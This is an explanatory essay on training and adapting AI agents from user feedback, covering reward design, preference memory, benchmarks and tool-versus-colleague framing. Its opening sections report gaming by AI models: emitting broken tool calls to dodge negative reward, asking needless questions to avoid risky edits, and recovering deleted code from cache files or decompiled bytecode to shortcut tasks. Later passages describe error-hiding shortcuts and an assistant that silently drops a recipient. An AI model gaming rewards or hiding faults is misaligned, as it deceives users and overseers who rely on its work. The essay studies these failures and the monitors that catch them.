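Suppose a success gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets −1. A real attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success then has an expected reward of −0.6, while an example with a broken call is discarded, which amounts to a reward of 0. Training makes real attempts at such tasks less likely. Because the probabilities of all outputs must add up to one, broken calls become more likely even though they are never rewarded. This would happen without any intention on the model's part, although Jackson and colleagues call the broken calls deliberate.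 Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

The other reward hack was harder to recognise because the behaviour is often right. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and a user with a vague request wants such questions. But part of the reward came from the edits the agent made, and code it did not write could not lower its score. The reward never made asking worse than editing, so the number of edits would have kept falling. Tab's design depends on a reward of 0 for doing nothing, but the same reward let Composer avoid any difficult task.

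Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward, though it does not say how. One option would be a small penalty for each question. With rewards of 1 for a successful edit and −1 for a failed one, a penalty of 0.2 means that asking has a higher expected reward than editing only when the edit's chance of success is below 40%, instead of 50%. However, a flat penalty also discourages questions needed to clarify vague requests.

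### Do real users expose reward hacks?

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes reward hacking a bigger risk, but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". Jackson and colleagues say this depends on the reward truly capturing what users want, but a reward hack is a case where it does not.

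Cursor's own two examples give the claim little support, because a user's objection helps only if the system records it and counts it against the right behaviour. Users could see the needless questions, and many must have been annoyed when a broken call left a task unfinished. But Cursor's system threw away the examples with broken calls and didn't penalise the questions. Cursor discovered the drop in edits through monitoring.

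Failures that users do not notice are a more serious problem. Suppose a real fix satisfies the user 70% of the time, and a shortcut that hides the error satisfies everyone who fails to spot it. The shortcut gets more reward on average as long as fewer than 30% of users spot it. Users also have to spot it quickly, because Composer receives most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a fault that appears a week later comes too late to affect the reward. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, fewer than 14% of the testers refused a plainly dangerous action, which suggests that 30% is a lot to expect for a hidden fault. Cursor's claim therefore holds for failures that users notice soon and react to in a way the system records, but training may reward failures that don't meet those conditions.

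Cursor has had to look for some hacks itself, because a user who saw only the finished code would have had no reason to complain. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) reports several hacks from training on artificial tasks, such as rebuilding a feature that had been removed from a program. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and reconstructed a deleted function's signature from it. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to recover an interface it was supposed to work out. Cursor found these with automated tools that monitor what the agent does.

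In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team argues that reward hacking is inevitable when training keeps optimizing an imperfect measure. The team used automated tests as the reward when training on coding tasks. It added a filter for badly specified tasks and a monitor that examined each step the agent took, which is a closer inspection than most users do. Across three benchmarks, the rate of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%.

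### Learning from the user's next message

A user's written reply often contains information about what they would have preferred, which a reward of −0.25 does not. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a training system that uses both rewards and written replies, and tests it on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant.

When the user replies, a second language model, the judge, reads the assistant's output and the reply, then votes on the output. It is instructed to vote +1 if the user says thanks or moves on to something else, −1 if the user asks the assistant to redo, correct or rephrase the output, and 0 if the reply is ambiguous. If the system collects several votes, the majority decides.

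These instructions rely on strong assumptions about what a reply means. If a manager gives up on a draft and turns to the next task, the draft can get +1 because the manager has moved on. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and, after receiving one, says it should be vegan, the first recipe gets −1 because the user has requested a change, even though the recipe was a fair answer to the question. The instructions explicitly tell the judge not to treat a change request as a neutral new instruction.

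If the reply contains a useful correction, the judge also writes a hint of one to three sentences. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who says "you should have checked the file first". The system adds the hint to the original prompt and calculates how likely the same model would have been to choose each token with the hint. Training moves the probabilities of the model without the hint towards those of the model with the hint, which acts as a teacher. This technique is called on-policy distillation.

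Suppose the manager answers a draft with "less formal, please". Without this hint, the model opens the email with "Dear" 60% of the time and "Hi" 30%. With the hint, it uses "Dear" 10% of the time and "Hi" 80%. Training lowers the probability of "Dear", raises that of "Hi", and barely changes the probabilities of words that the hint does not affect. A vote of −1 on its own would have made every word of the draft less likely, including the ones she was happy with.

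The system combines the two signals in one loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The loss for the token at position $i$ is a weighted sum of a part based on votes and a part based on hints:

$$L_i=w_{\text{vote}}\,V_i+w_{\text{hint}}\,H_i$$

Here $V_i$ is a form of policy gradient based on the judge's vote, and $H_i$ pulls the model towards the teacher. Both terms have a weight of 1 by default. They complement each other because almost every reply yields a vote, while hints are rarer but contain much more information.

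A bad hint could push the model far in the wrong direction, so Wang and colleagues cap each hint's influence on any one token. In the example, the drop from 60% to 10% changes the logarithm of the probability by −1.8, which the cap reduces to −1. The system also generates several candidate hints and uses the one whose teacher's predictions best match the model's own most likely tokens. In a test with a larger model, choosing a hint at random instead raised the number of sessions needed from about 12.5 to 16.1.

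The assistant matched a user's preferences after an average of 10.3 sessions, compared with 14.1 when trained on votes alone and 29.7 when trained on hints alone. A language model simulated the users, playing a student who wanted homework that did not look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. Wang and colleagues counted a preference as learned once the assistant satisfied it in its first response, without being told, in three sessions in a row.

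The figure of 10.3 also comes from a set-up in which all three users trained one shared model. When each user trained a separate model, the average rose to 15.0 sessions. Mem0, a system that stores notes about the user without changing the weights, needed 15.1. So for a single user, changing the weights was hardly faster than taking notes, although notes take up space in the prompt whenever the assistant reads them. Wang and colleagues suspect that shared training helped because the three users' goals were related. They did not test users who wanted opposite things from the same model.

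The preferences were also simple enough for a program to check: no bold text or numbered lists, at least 100 tokens of grading, and phrases such as "well done!". In one published example, the untrained assistant's comment was "Correct answer: 189 hours." After training, it wrote several paragraphs of praise, with emoji and the words "Brilliant work!". The simulated teacher had asked for warmth and would never tire of it, but a real teacher might after ten such comments. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading or malicious feedback could poison a model trained this way, and that weights trained on one person may contain private information.

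Composer 2.5 uses nearly the same technique. If the agent calls a tool that does not exist, Cursor inserts at that point in the record a reminder listing the available tools, and trains the model on that turn only. Cursor says it uses such hints for behaviours it wants to change, from coding style to communication, whereas OpenClaw-RL takes its hints from whatever the user says.

### Alternatives to rewarding the click

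A rejected suggestion can yield a better training example if the tool's developer records what the user writes instead. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for a code-completion tool at Tencent. The system records the text before and after the cursor, waits until the programmer leaves that spot, and takes whatever code is now between the two. A language model trims that code to the length of a useful suggestion, and the completion model learns to imitate the result. This kind of training does not require on-policy data, meaning outputs generated by the model being trained.

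Over five months, the acceptance rate among Tencent's own programmers rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users, a model trained this way reached 37.6%, compared with 25.0% for the earlier model. The team kept improving its methods during those five months, so the internal figures don't isolate the effect of any one change. A model trained by imitation also has to learn when to suggest nothing. Dong and colleagues included about one example in eleven where the right output was nothing, and found that too many of these made the model reluctant to suggest anything. They also caution that the final code may be a programmer's temporary "compromise", in which case the model would learn to produce what people settled for.

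*The Verification Horizon* describes using people's reactions to train a model on longer recordings of coding agents at work. The Qwen Team divided each recording into stretches that the feedback marked as good, bad or neutral, then trained the model to make the good stretches more likely and the bad ones less likely than they were under the original model. On an internal benchmark, the trained model solved 28.1% of tasks, compared with 14.8% for a model that imitated all the recordings equally. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, the gain was smaller, from 54.2% to 59.8%.

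Leaving out the bad stretches and imitating only the rest did worse than imitating everything, averaging 37.2% rather than 41.8% on three benchmarks. Work that a user rejected evidently still contains much worth learning, which a single negative score for the whole attempt would hide.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), published in November, describes a model whose reward comes from another language model rather than directly from users' clicks. The other model grades each suggestion on qualities such as correctness and whether the edit is necessary. Recorded acceptances and rejections help the developers choose between versions of the model. A version that shows more suggestions may collect more acceptances but also interrupt users more often, so the developers use several measures. They count dismissed and ignored suggestions separately, and check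 how many accepted characters remain after 30 seconds and after five minutes.

In an A/B test, the newest Copilot model and its editor settings reduced dismissed suggestions by 10.06% per user, but this drop was not statistically significant after the developers corrected for the number of comparisons. The amount of accepted code that users kept did not change significantly either. In a different experiment, the developers left the model unchanged and stopped the editor from showing an ignored suggestion again, and dismissals fell by 22.40%. Many of the earlier dismissals were evidently a reaction to seeing the same suggestion twice. Using them as negative rewards would have trained the model to avoid code that users might have accepted at a better moment.

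## How does an agent adapt to one user without retraining?

When the project manager changes "Dear" to "Hi" in an email to a supplier, her assistant can adapt without any change to the model's weights. It can store a note such as "informal greetings to suppliers" in its preference memory and retrieve that note before the next supplier email.

In the OpenClaw-RL tests, taking notes was about as fast as training a separate model for each user. The two methods differ more in other respects:

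| | Preference memory | Weight update |
|---|---|---|
| When a change takes effect | At the next request | After the next training run, about five hours for Composer |
| Can the user read it? | Yes, it is ordinary text | No |
| How to undo it | Edit or delete the note | Restore the old weights or train again |
| Whom it affects | One user | Everyone who shares the weights |

A note works only if the agent retrieves it at the right moment and the model applies it correctly. It gives the model information about the user but doesn't make the model more capable.

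### Notes from edits

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) is the starting point for this approach in writing assistants. The paper argues against training a model for each user because doing so would be expensive for millions of people, could undo the safety properties that developers had tested before release, and would leave the user with nothing to read or correct.

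The CIPHER algorithm stores a short description of the user's taste for each document it works on. When a new document arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier ones, for example five, has a language model merge their descriptions into one, and uses the result to write a draft. If the user edits the draft heavily, the language model compares the two versions and writes a new description that explains the edits. If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores the description it just used. So when the user sends a draft without reading it, CIPHER still stores another copy of its current guess about their taste.

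Gao and colleagues measured success by the number of tokens the user had to insert, delete or replace over 200 documents. GPT-4 played a user who preferred different styles for different kinds of document, such as brief bullet points for Wikipedia articles and questions and answers for film reviews. The agent was not told which kind of document it had. Compared with an agent that learned nothing, the best version of CIPHER reduced editing from 48,269 tokens to 32,974 for summaries, and from 31,103 to 8,391 for emails. With an agent given the user's true preferences, the user edited only 6,573 tokens for summaries and 1,851 for emails.

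Two agents that kept one description of the user's preferences for every kind of document did worse on summaries than an agent that learned nothing, needing 57,915 and 65,218 tokens of edits. On emails, they did better than the agent that learned nothing, needing 26,852 and 24,562 tokens, but much worse than CIPHER. A note that suits the manager's emails to suppliers can spoil her letters to lawyers, so the agent has to learn where a preference applies as well as what it is.

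The evidence from people is limited. Three people edited 20 summaries, some written by CIPHER and some by an agent that had been given the true preferences. They changed 211 tokens in CIPHER's summaries and 98 in the other agent's. But the researchers had told them which preference to follow, so the test shows little about how well CIPHER infers a person's own taste.

Fewer edits also don't necessarily mean better notes. In the email task, the version of CIPHER that needed the fewest edits wrote notes that matched the right preference only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Another version matched 49% of the time but needed about 50% more edits, although results varied widely between runs. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025), which builds on the same test, states that a penalty based on edits must correlate closely with the quality of the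 inferred preference.

That paper infers preferences from samples of the user's own writing. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) warns that requiring people to write summaries from scratch to provide such samples would probably worsen their experience. Other researchers have returned to updating the model's weights. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses several ways to train a model on edits, finds that none is always best, and gets the best results in two domains by combining them.

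### Ask, act, then correct

CIPHER learns only after it has produced a draft. An agent that buys things or moves objects may do better to ask first. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) presents PAHF, a framework that learns both before and after the agent acts.

Suppose a user asks a household robot for her favourite drink, and the fridge holds Coke and Sprite. The robot searches its notes about her and finds nothing relevant, so it asks which she prefers. She says Coke, and the robot stores her answer and brings her one. The next time, it finds the note and brings a Coke without asking.

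Months later, the robot finds its note and brings her a Coke, and she says, "Actually, I like Sprite most now". A language model checks whether the remark contains anything personal worth keeping and, if so, condenses it into a note. A plain "thank you" would not be kept. If the new note closely resembles an old one, the model merges the two and replaces the old text. Otherwise it adds a new entry.

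Corrections can also narrow a preference. In another example, a user named Kate tells the agent that she likes Coke. It brings her one when she is sleepy, and she replies that she prefers tea at those times. She still likes Coke in general, but the agent had applied that preference too widely.

### How many mistakes to expect

Liang and colleagues prove that such an agent needs both questions and corrections. In their model, the agent does one task in each of $T$ rounds. In round $t$, the user's true preferences are $M_t^*$ and the agent's notes about them are $\hat M_t$. The true preferences change at most $K$ times. The loss $L_t$ is 1 if the agent's action $a_t$ differs from $a_t^*$, the best action under the true preferences, and 0 otherwise.

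A round is ambiguous if the best possible guess from everything the agent has observed would still be wrong with probability at least $\varepsilon_0$, a fixed number above zero. A fraction $\gamma$ of rounds are ambiguous, and in each of these the agent may ask up to $k$ questions, each with $m$ possible answers. In the formulas below, $\Omega(x)$ means at least in proportion to $x$, and $O(x)$ means at most in proportion to $x$.

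The first proposition concerns changing preferences. If no round is ambiguous and preferences can change at least once, an agent that never uses corrections makes a number of mistakes that grows with the number of rounds:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_t\Big]=\Omega(T)$$

An agent that updates its notes after the first mistake following each change makes only $O(K)$ mistakes.

In the proof, a user orders 100 drinks and switches from Coke to Sprite at a random point. Without corrections, the robot receives the same requests and sees the same fridge no matter when the switch happens, so its choices cannot depend on the timing. If it always brings Coke, it averages about 50 mistakes. The best fixed plan, bringing Coke for the first half and Sprite for the second, still averages 25, while a robot that learns from a correction makes one.

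Asking beforehand doesn't help here because the robot asks only when it is uncertain. The note lists "Coke", so the robot is confident and doesn't ask, even though the note is out of date.

This result depends on the rule for when to ask, because a question could reveal the change. A robot that asked "Still Coke?" before every tenth drink would ask ten questions and make at most nine mistakes. Halfway through the 100 drinks, a robot that knew the switch could come at any time would estimate about an even chance that it had already happened. That round is ambiguous by Liang and colleagues' definition, so the robot could ask. The proposition therefore applies to agents that treat a stored preference as settled.

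The second proposition concerns missing information. If preferences never change but a fraction $\gamma$ of the $T$ rounds is ambiguous, an agent that never asks questions makes $\Omega(\gamma T)$ mistakes. One that asks up to $k$ questions in each ambiguous round makes $O(\gamma T m^{-k})$ mistakes in those rounds. This bound assumes that the user answers truthfully and that the questions are "balanced", meaning that every answer cuts the probability of a wrong action by a factor of at least $m$. If 20 of 100 rounds are ambiguous, asking one balanced question with four possible answers in each ambiguous round leaves at most 5 mistakes on average, and asking two leaves at most 1.25.

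A theorem combines the two results. It measures regret, $\mathcal R_T$, which is the number of extra mistakes the agent makes compared with an ideal agent that always knows the user's preferences. Since the ideal agent makes no mistakes, regret is simply the agent's own total:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal R_T]=O\big(K+\gamma T m^{-k}\big)$$

With two changes of preference and two questions per ambiguous round, the agent in the example makes at most 2 + 1.25 = 3.25 mistakes on average. If $k$ grows with the logarithm of $T$, the bound falls to $O(K+\gamma)$. In the example, this takes four questions per ambiguous round, or 80 in all. The bound doesn't include the burden of answering those questions, which most users would mind.

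The $K$ in the bound is also correct only if a single correction updates every preference that changed. The robot can't infer from "I like Sprite most now" whether Kate still wants tea when she is sleepy. If several preferences change together, the robot may have to make a separate mistake to discover each change.

### Results on two benchmarks

Liang and colleagues tested the framework with simulated users on two sets of tasks. In the household tasks, a robot chose an item for one of 40 users or decided where to put something. In the shopping tasks, an agent chose one of three products for one of 20 users, or bought nothing if none was acceptable. The agents first learned each user's preferences and took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agents learn again, and tested them again. The table shows the percentage of test tasks each agent got right.

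| Agent | Household, original preferences | Household, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. Its notes were out of date, and Liang and colleagues observed that it had stopped asking. In the shopping tasks, however, the same kind of agent improved from 34.4% to 56.0% after the change, which one would not expect from the first proposition.

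Corrections account for most of PAHF's advantage. Adding questions to corrections raised the scores by 0.5 to 3.4 points, and the smallest gain is within the margin of error. Questions helped more at the beginning, when an agent without them could learn only by making mistakes, which matter more when choosing a laptop than a drink.

### When the user doesn't correct the agent

The theory assumes that the user accurately corrects every mistake in an unambiguous round, and the simulated users were built to do so. The agents also repeated the same learning tasks several times, which gave them more chances to receive a correction they had missed.

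Real users let many mistakes pass. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* describes explicit feedback as highly informative but typically sparse. If there is only a 20% chance that the user corrects each wrong drink, because drinking the Coke is easier than saying something, the robot will make an average of five mistakes after each change instead of one. If she never corrects it, it will keep bringing Coke.

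PAHF leaves its memory unchanged when the user gives no feedback. This has one advantage over CIPHER, because silence doesn't add support to a wrong note. But the robot keeps using the note, and it has no record of whether the user confirmed a preference yesterday or last mentioned it a year ago.

An inaccurate correction can overwrite the user's usual preference. If she asks for Sprite because she has an upset stomach, the robot may permanently replace "Coke" with "Sprite". Liang and colleagues say their framework has no explicit way to handle inconsistent or mistaken feedback, and suggest that future systems detect such conflicts and ask the user about them.

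### Learning from reuse and reversals

Two designs from late 2026 collect evidence from what people do with a suggestion, so they depend less on spoken corrections. *Promptile* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that searches a person's old chatbot conversations for instructions worth reusing, such as "no more than fifty words". When the person starts a new request, the extension suggests relevant instructions, which they can keep, delete, move or rewrite.

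Promptile records whether the user accepts, rejects, replaces or revises each fragment. If the user repeatedly rewrites a fragment, Promptile stores the new wording and offers it in similar situations. If the user often removes a fragment in a particular kind of task, Promptile ranks it lower for similar tasks but doesn't erase it everywhere.

Wan and colleagues compared Promptile with ChatGPT with memory switched on in a study of 16 students. The students typed an average of 51 characters per task with Promptile and 92 with ChatGPT. Fifteen students changed at least one of Promptile's suggestions. On average, they deleted 1.24 fragments per task but revised only 0.32, so most of their negative feedback showed which fragments they didn't want but not what they would have preferred. The results support the value of reusing old instructions, but because each student used Promptile for only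 one 15-minute task, the study could not test whether its suggestions improve as it learns from edits.

The video-editing system CineAssist is more cautious about what counts as a preference. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing with Cinematic Language*, describe its Preference Learner, which draws on the options a creator selects, edits, confirms or reverts. It stores each piece of evidence as a comparison:

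$$p=(c,d,a,b,\rho)$$

Here $c$ is the context (the intended effect and the content of the image), $d$ is the aspect of the shot in question, $a$ and $b$ are the alternatives, and $\rho$ indicates which one the creator preferred. For example, a creator who wants a lone figure in a large room to look lonely might choose empty space around the figure over a centred composition. The system records a preference for empty space in lonely scenes of that kind, but draws no conclusion about the creator's general taste.

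A preference starts as "observed". It becomes "tentative" when the same choice recurs, and "corroborated" after consistent choices in comparable contexts. Opposing choices make it "contradicted" and, if they persist, "retired". Only corroborated preferences can shape a later task, and only if the creator confirms them. In the email example, one deleted greeting would not affect the next draft, whereas CIPHER might act on it at once. This caution slows learning, both at the start and after a real change of taste.

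Six experts each made five videos with CineAssist. For six new images, they then compared pairs of videos made with and without their learned preferences. The system matched their preferences 77.8% of the time, or in 28 of 36 comparisons. This is encouraging given how little evidence the system had to learn from. But five tasks are too few for anyone's taste to change much, so the study tested how the system learns preferences and barely tested how it drops outdated ones.

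### When stored preferences go stale

People often change their preferences without saying so, and an agent has to infer the change from events or later behaviour. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests this. According to *CAPTURE* (2026), the benchmark follows 360 simulated users over roughly six months and separates failures to find a preference from failures to update it.

One experiment used 200 questions to compare conversations that only implied a life event had changed a user's preference with conversations that added a sentence in which the user said so. On the 109 questions where the life event was the only evidence, GPT-6 Astra answered 20.2% correctly when the change was implied and 46.8% when the user stated it. Gemini 4 improved from 51.4% to 63.3%. Both models still made many mistakes when the user stated the change.

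When a user's history is long, the agent also has to find the relevant parts of it. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates 56 users of food delivery, restaurant and travel services. The users' preferences appear, change and disappear over time, and the agent has to infer them from conversations and records of searches and orders. About a fifth of this activity is misleading, such as an order placed for somebody else.

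Chen and colleagues compared two kinds of memory. In one, the model rewrites a single summary of the user's preferences whenever new records arrive. In the other, the system stores the records themselves and retrieves the passages most similar to the current request, up to a maximum of eight.

One simulated user switched from spicy food to light Cantonese dishes in March. In June, the retrieval system still returned her old orders for spicy noodles and hotpot. In September, when she asked for a dessert, its closest match was a spicy Sichuan meal from four years earlier. By December she had stopped eating pork, but the system returned old orders for pork hotpot and nothing about the change. It ranked passages by their similarity to the request, and an outdated order can be as similar as a recent one. The rewritten summary recorded all of these changes.

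This user was chosen to illustrate the difference and is a favourable case for summaries. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the May 2026 test, completed 50% of tasks across all users when given the whole history, 45% with a rewritten summary and 43% with retrieval. Some weaker models did better with a memory than with the whole history, probably because they performed poorly on so much text. Average scores tended to fall over a user's first ten tasks, as the history grew.

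An agent may still need to know about a preference after the user has withdrawn it. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a memory that marks a withdrawn preference "retracted" instead of deleting it. In one of its test cases, three of the possible answers rely on the old preference in different words. The agent can recognise and avoid these answers only because the record still names the preference. Without the "retracted" mark, it might have chosen one of them.

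An up-to-date note about a user's preference also needs limits on its use. *Always-On Agents* (2026) discusses which tasks, tools and periods of time a stored preference may apply to, and whether it is advice or a default the agent can act on. For example, a preference for fast checkout doesn't give the agent permission to skip confirming a purchase.

An agent can know a user's preferences and still fail to act on them. When Chen and colleagues gave the models each user's true preferences, the best-performing model families averaged only 51% to 53%. The models did worse on tasks where they had to notice missing information. For example, a user who drinks strong coffee in the morning and low-caffeine coffee in the afternoon asks for a coffee before a meeting without saying when the meeting is. The agent's notes contain the relevant preference, so an agent that asks questions only when its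 notes are empty would not ask for the time. Claude models averaged 27% on such tasks, compared with 46% on ordinary personalised tasks.

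## Does it matter whether the agent is treated as a tool or as a colleague?

An assistant that notices a missing meeting time and asks about it behaves more like a colleague than a tool. A tool does what its user tells it to do, while a colleague infers unstated wishes, takes initiative and sometimes objects. These are differences in design, but "tool" and "colleague" are also labels, which can change while the software stays the same. A company can give a name and a job title to a program that only follows instructions, or sell a very independent one as ordinary software.

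Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) use "AI employee" in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* to mean an agent that an organisation has given a standard role, with defined tasks, access to data or some authority to act. They note that the underlying technology is often the same as in an agent that a person operates directly.

### An agent that drops a name

Suppose the project manager's assistant copies her director on every client email, and she deletes the director's name from two drafts. She may no longer want the director copied at all, in which case she would delete the name nine times in ten. Or she may decide case by case and delete it only from routine emails, about three times in ten. If the assistant initially gives these two explanations equal probability, the two deletions raise the probability of the first to 90%.

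A 90% chance that the manager wants the director left off an email doesn't determine what the assistant should do next. A tool-like assistant keeps copying the director until the manager changes the setting, so she has to delete the name each time but knows what to expect. A colleague-like assistant might leave the name off the third draft, ask whether to stop adding it, or point out that this email changes a price and that the director wants to see price changes. A developer can build any of these behaviours without the others. The riskiest agent is probably one that infers and acts without mentioning it, because the manager can easily overlook a missing name. At 90%, asking is worthwhile if wrongly leaving the director off would be more than ten times as bad for the manager as answering a question.

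Suppose the company renames the assistant "Sam" and lists it as a communications associate. The probability is still 90%, and the third draft is the same. But the manager may read the list of recipients less closely, and may think "Sam left you off" instead of "I left you off" if the director complains.

### Less to specify, and help with forming a preference

The main argument for a colleague-like design is that users can't write down everything they want. With a pure tool, the manager would have to write a rule for choosing the right recipients that covers prices, deadlines, complaints and all the exceptions. An assistant that infers the rule from her edits saves her that work, and one that can object may catch a case she forgot.

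Sometimes the user has no preference for the agent to infer. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, give the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, which affects the terrain a boot can handle. Asking this buyer which lug depth they prefer is useless until they know what it does. Saracay and colleagues sort the features of a product by what a person needs before they can form a preference:

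| Kind of feature | Example | What helps the user |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Price or size | A question is enough |
| Experience | A detachable hood | Seeing examples |
| Credence | Viscose or lyocell fabric | A technical explanation |

Their model of the user, CoPref, keeps track of a preference state $S_t$, which is the set of features the user has an opinion about at turn $t$ of the conversation. If $A_t$ is the set of features that the agent's message raises in a suitable way, then

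$$S_{t+1}=S_t\cup A_t$$

Most earlier tests assume that $S_t$ contains every feature from the start. Under that assumption, the best strategy is to ask the user many questions, and GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine.

To check the model, Saracay and colleagues had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater. Each answered questions about ten features and could ask for examples or an explanation instead of answering. Every participant did so at least once. They then stated a preference in 85% of the cases where they asked for examples and 75% of those where they asked for an explanation. The researchers counted any written preference as a success, so the study doesn't show that these preferences were well founded or would last.

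In one shopping benchmark, an agent talks to a simulated user for up to five turns and then recommends five items. It succeeds only if the right item is among the five and the user has learned enough to pick it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences in advance, but agent and user together succeeded only 27.6% of the time when they had to work out those preferences in conversation. None of the five models tested, all since overtaken by newer ones, exceeded 56% in any product category.

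The benchmark fixes the "right" item before the conversation begins, so it can reward an agent for helping a user discover a preference but cannot penalise one that talks a user into something. CoPref also assumes that people never revise or forget their preferences.

If a buyer accepts a pair of boots without knowing what lug depth is, the agent learns nothing about the lug depth they would want. A newly hired project manager may likewise delete the director's name without knowing that the director signs off on price changes. If the assistant explains this, she can form a preference about whether to include the name. If it silently adapts instead, it learns from a deletion whose significance she didn't understand.

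### Predictability and clear responsibility

A tool-like assistant that copied the director yesterday will do so tomorrow. An assistant that adjusts itself is less predictable. Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026) argue in *Taming artificial intelligence* that people who are accountable for an AI system's results need control over it, and that a system that can adapt by itself gives even the experts who build it less control. In the email example, the assistant has changed who receives the manager's messages, but the director will still hold the manager responsible.

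Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026), in *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, found the same concern among people who build AI products. They interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies, and returned to 15 of them to refine the analysis. The interviewers did not bring up "tool" or "teammate", but participants kept making the distinction. Participants were comfortable with a language model that made suggestions while a person decided. One software engineer said, "I'm accountable, so I need to be able to stand behind the decision."

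Participants hesitated when a model contributed to the judgement itself, because they could no longer say who was responsible for a mistake. Some teams narrowed the model's task or added review steps until its role was clear. Others abandoned a system even though they expected it to perform well. But participants liked working with a model as a teammate in brainstorming and early design, where it offered other ways to see a problem and a person still made the final decision.

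These interviews show what people in three companies felt able to justify to their employers. Vishwarupe and colleagues didn't measure whether the tool-like systems produced fewer errors, or whether a model's disagreement improved anyone's work.

Responsibility can also be clearly assigned to someone who has little real control. OpenAI assured users of its agent that "you're always in control", on the grounds that ChatGPT asks permission before it does anything of consequence. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) criticises this assurance. Asking permission makes the user responsible, but it gives them real control only if they read the requests carefully, and people approve most of them.

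### How much people want to hand over

Most people don't seem to want a pure tool or a fully independent colleague. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person judged nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. On a scale from 0 (no automation) to 4 (the entire task), travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support averaged 1.51. Communication, the closest match to the email assistant, had the largest share of people who wanted to hand over the whole task, but that share was only 25.3%.

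On a five-point scale, participants trusted a team of a human and an AI about as much as a human worker (3.43 and 3.41). They trusted an AI agent alone less (3.02). People who trusted the AI more, or wanted it to take the lead, also wanted more automation. After Wheeler and colleagues adjusted for the other factors, how much collaboration people thought a task needed made no difference to how much automation they wanted. So a person can want an agent to do most of the work and still want to be involved.

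The written answers describe such arrangements. Of 2,156 answers, 66.2% asked the AI to help or advise, 48.0% asked it to carry out the task, and 25.6% asked for both. One person wanted an agent to find an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming". Wheeler and colleagues call this preference bounded autonomy. Their count only partly supports it, since 8.8% of the answers explicitly asked to keep review, approval or the final decision, though other people may have assumed they would keep that control. The tasks were also hypothetical, and people may delegate differently when an agent has access to their inbox.

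### The "AI employee" experiment

The practice of describing AI as a colleague has spread quickly in business. Fortune (2026) cites a 2025 survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG in which 76% of executives said they viewed agentic AI more as a coworker than as a tool. When Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 31% said their leadership presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organisation chart or a similar chart.

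The researchers then tested how the label affects managers' reviews. They gave managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. Everyone in a field saw the same documents, but the researchers attributed them to an AI tool the manager had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. Of the 1,261 managers, 857 completed this part and 813 passed an attention check.

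The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged passages that were real errors) with recall $R$ (the share of real errors the manager flagged):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A manager who flags six passages in a document with ten errors, and is right about four, has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.40 and an F1 score of 0.50.

Across all managers, the "AI employee" label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The large differences appeared only among managers whose companies already had AI agents on the chart. The table compares the "AI employee" label with the "AI tool" label.

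| Outcome | All managers: "tool" | All managers: change with "employee" | Agents on chart: "tool" | Agents on chart: change with "employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Asked for further review | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility given to self | 59% | −1 point | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility given to the AI | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

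In the subgroup, the error score fell by 7 points (16% in relative terms), and requests for review rose by 22 points (44% in relative terms). The "human employee" label didn't produce the same pattern, so the problem isn't simply that managers check an employee's work less than their own.

One explanation is that the label changes whom people blame for errors. Wiles told the trade publication HRD, in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, that people who make a mistake in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but if they call the spreadsheet Steve, they may start to think Steve made it. According to Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, a manager in the study said that when something goes wrong at their company, people ask why Kevin, an AI agent, made a mistake.

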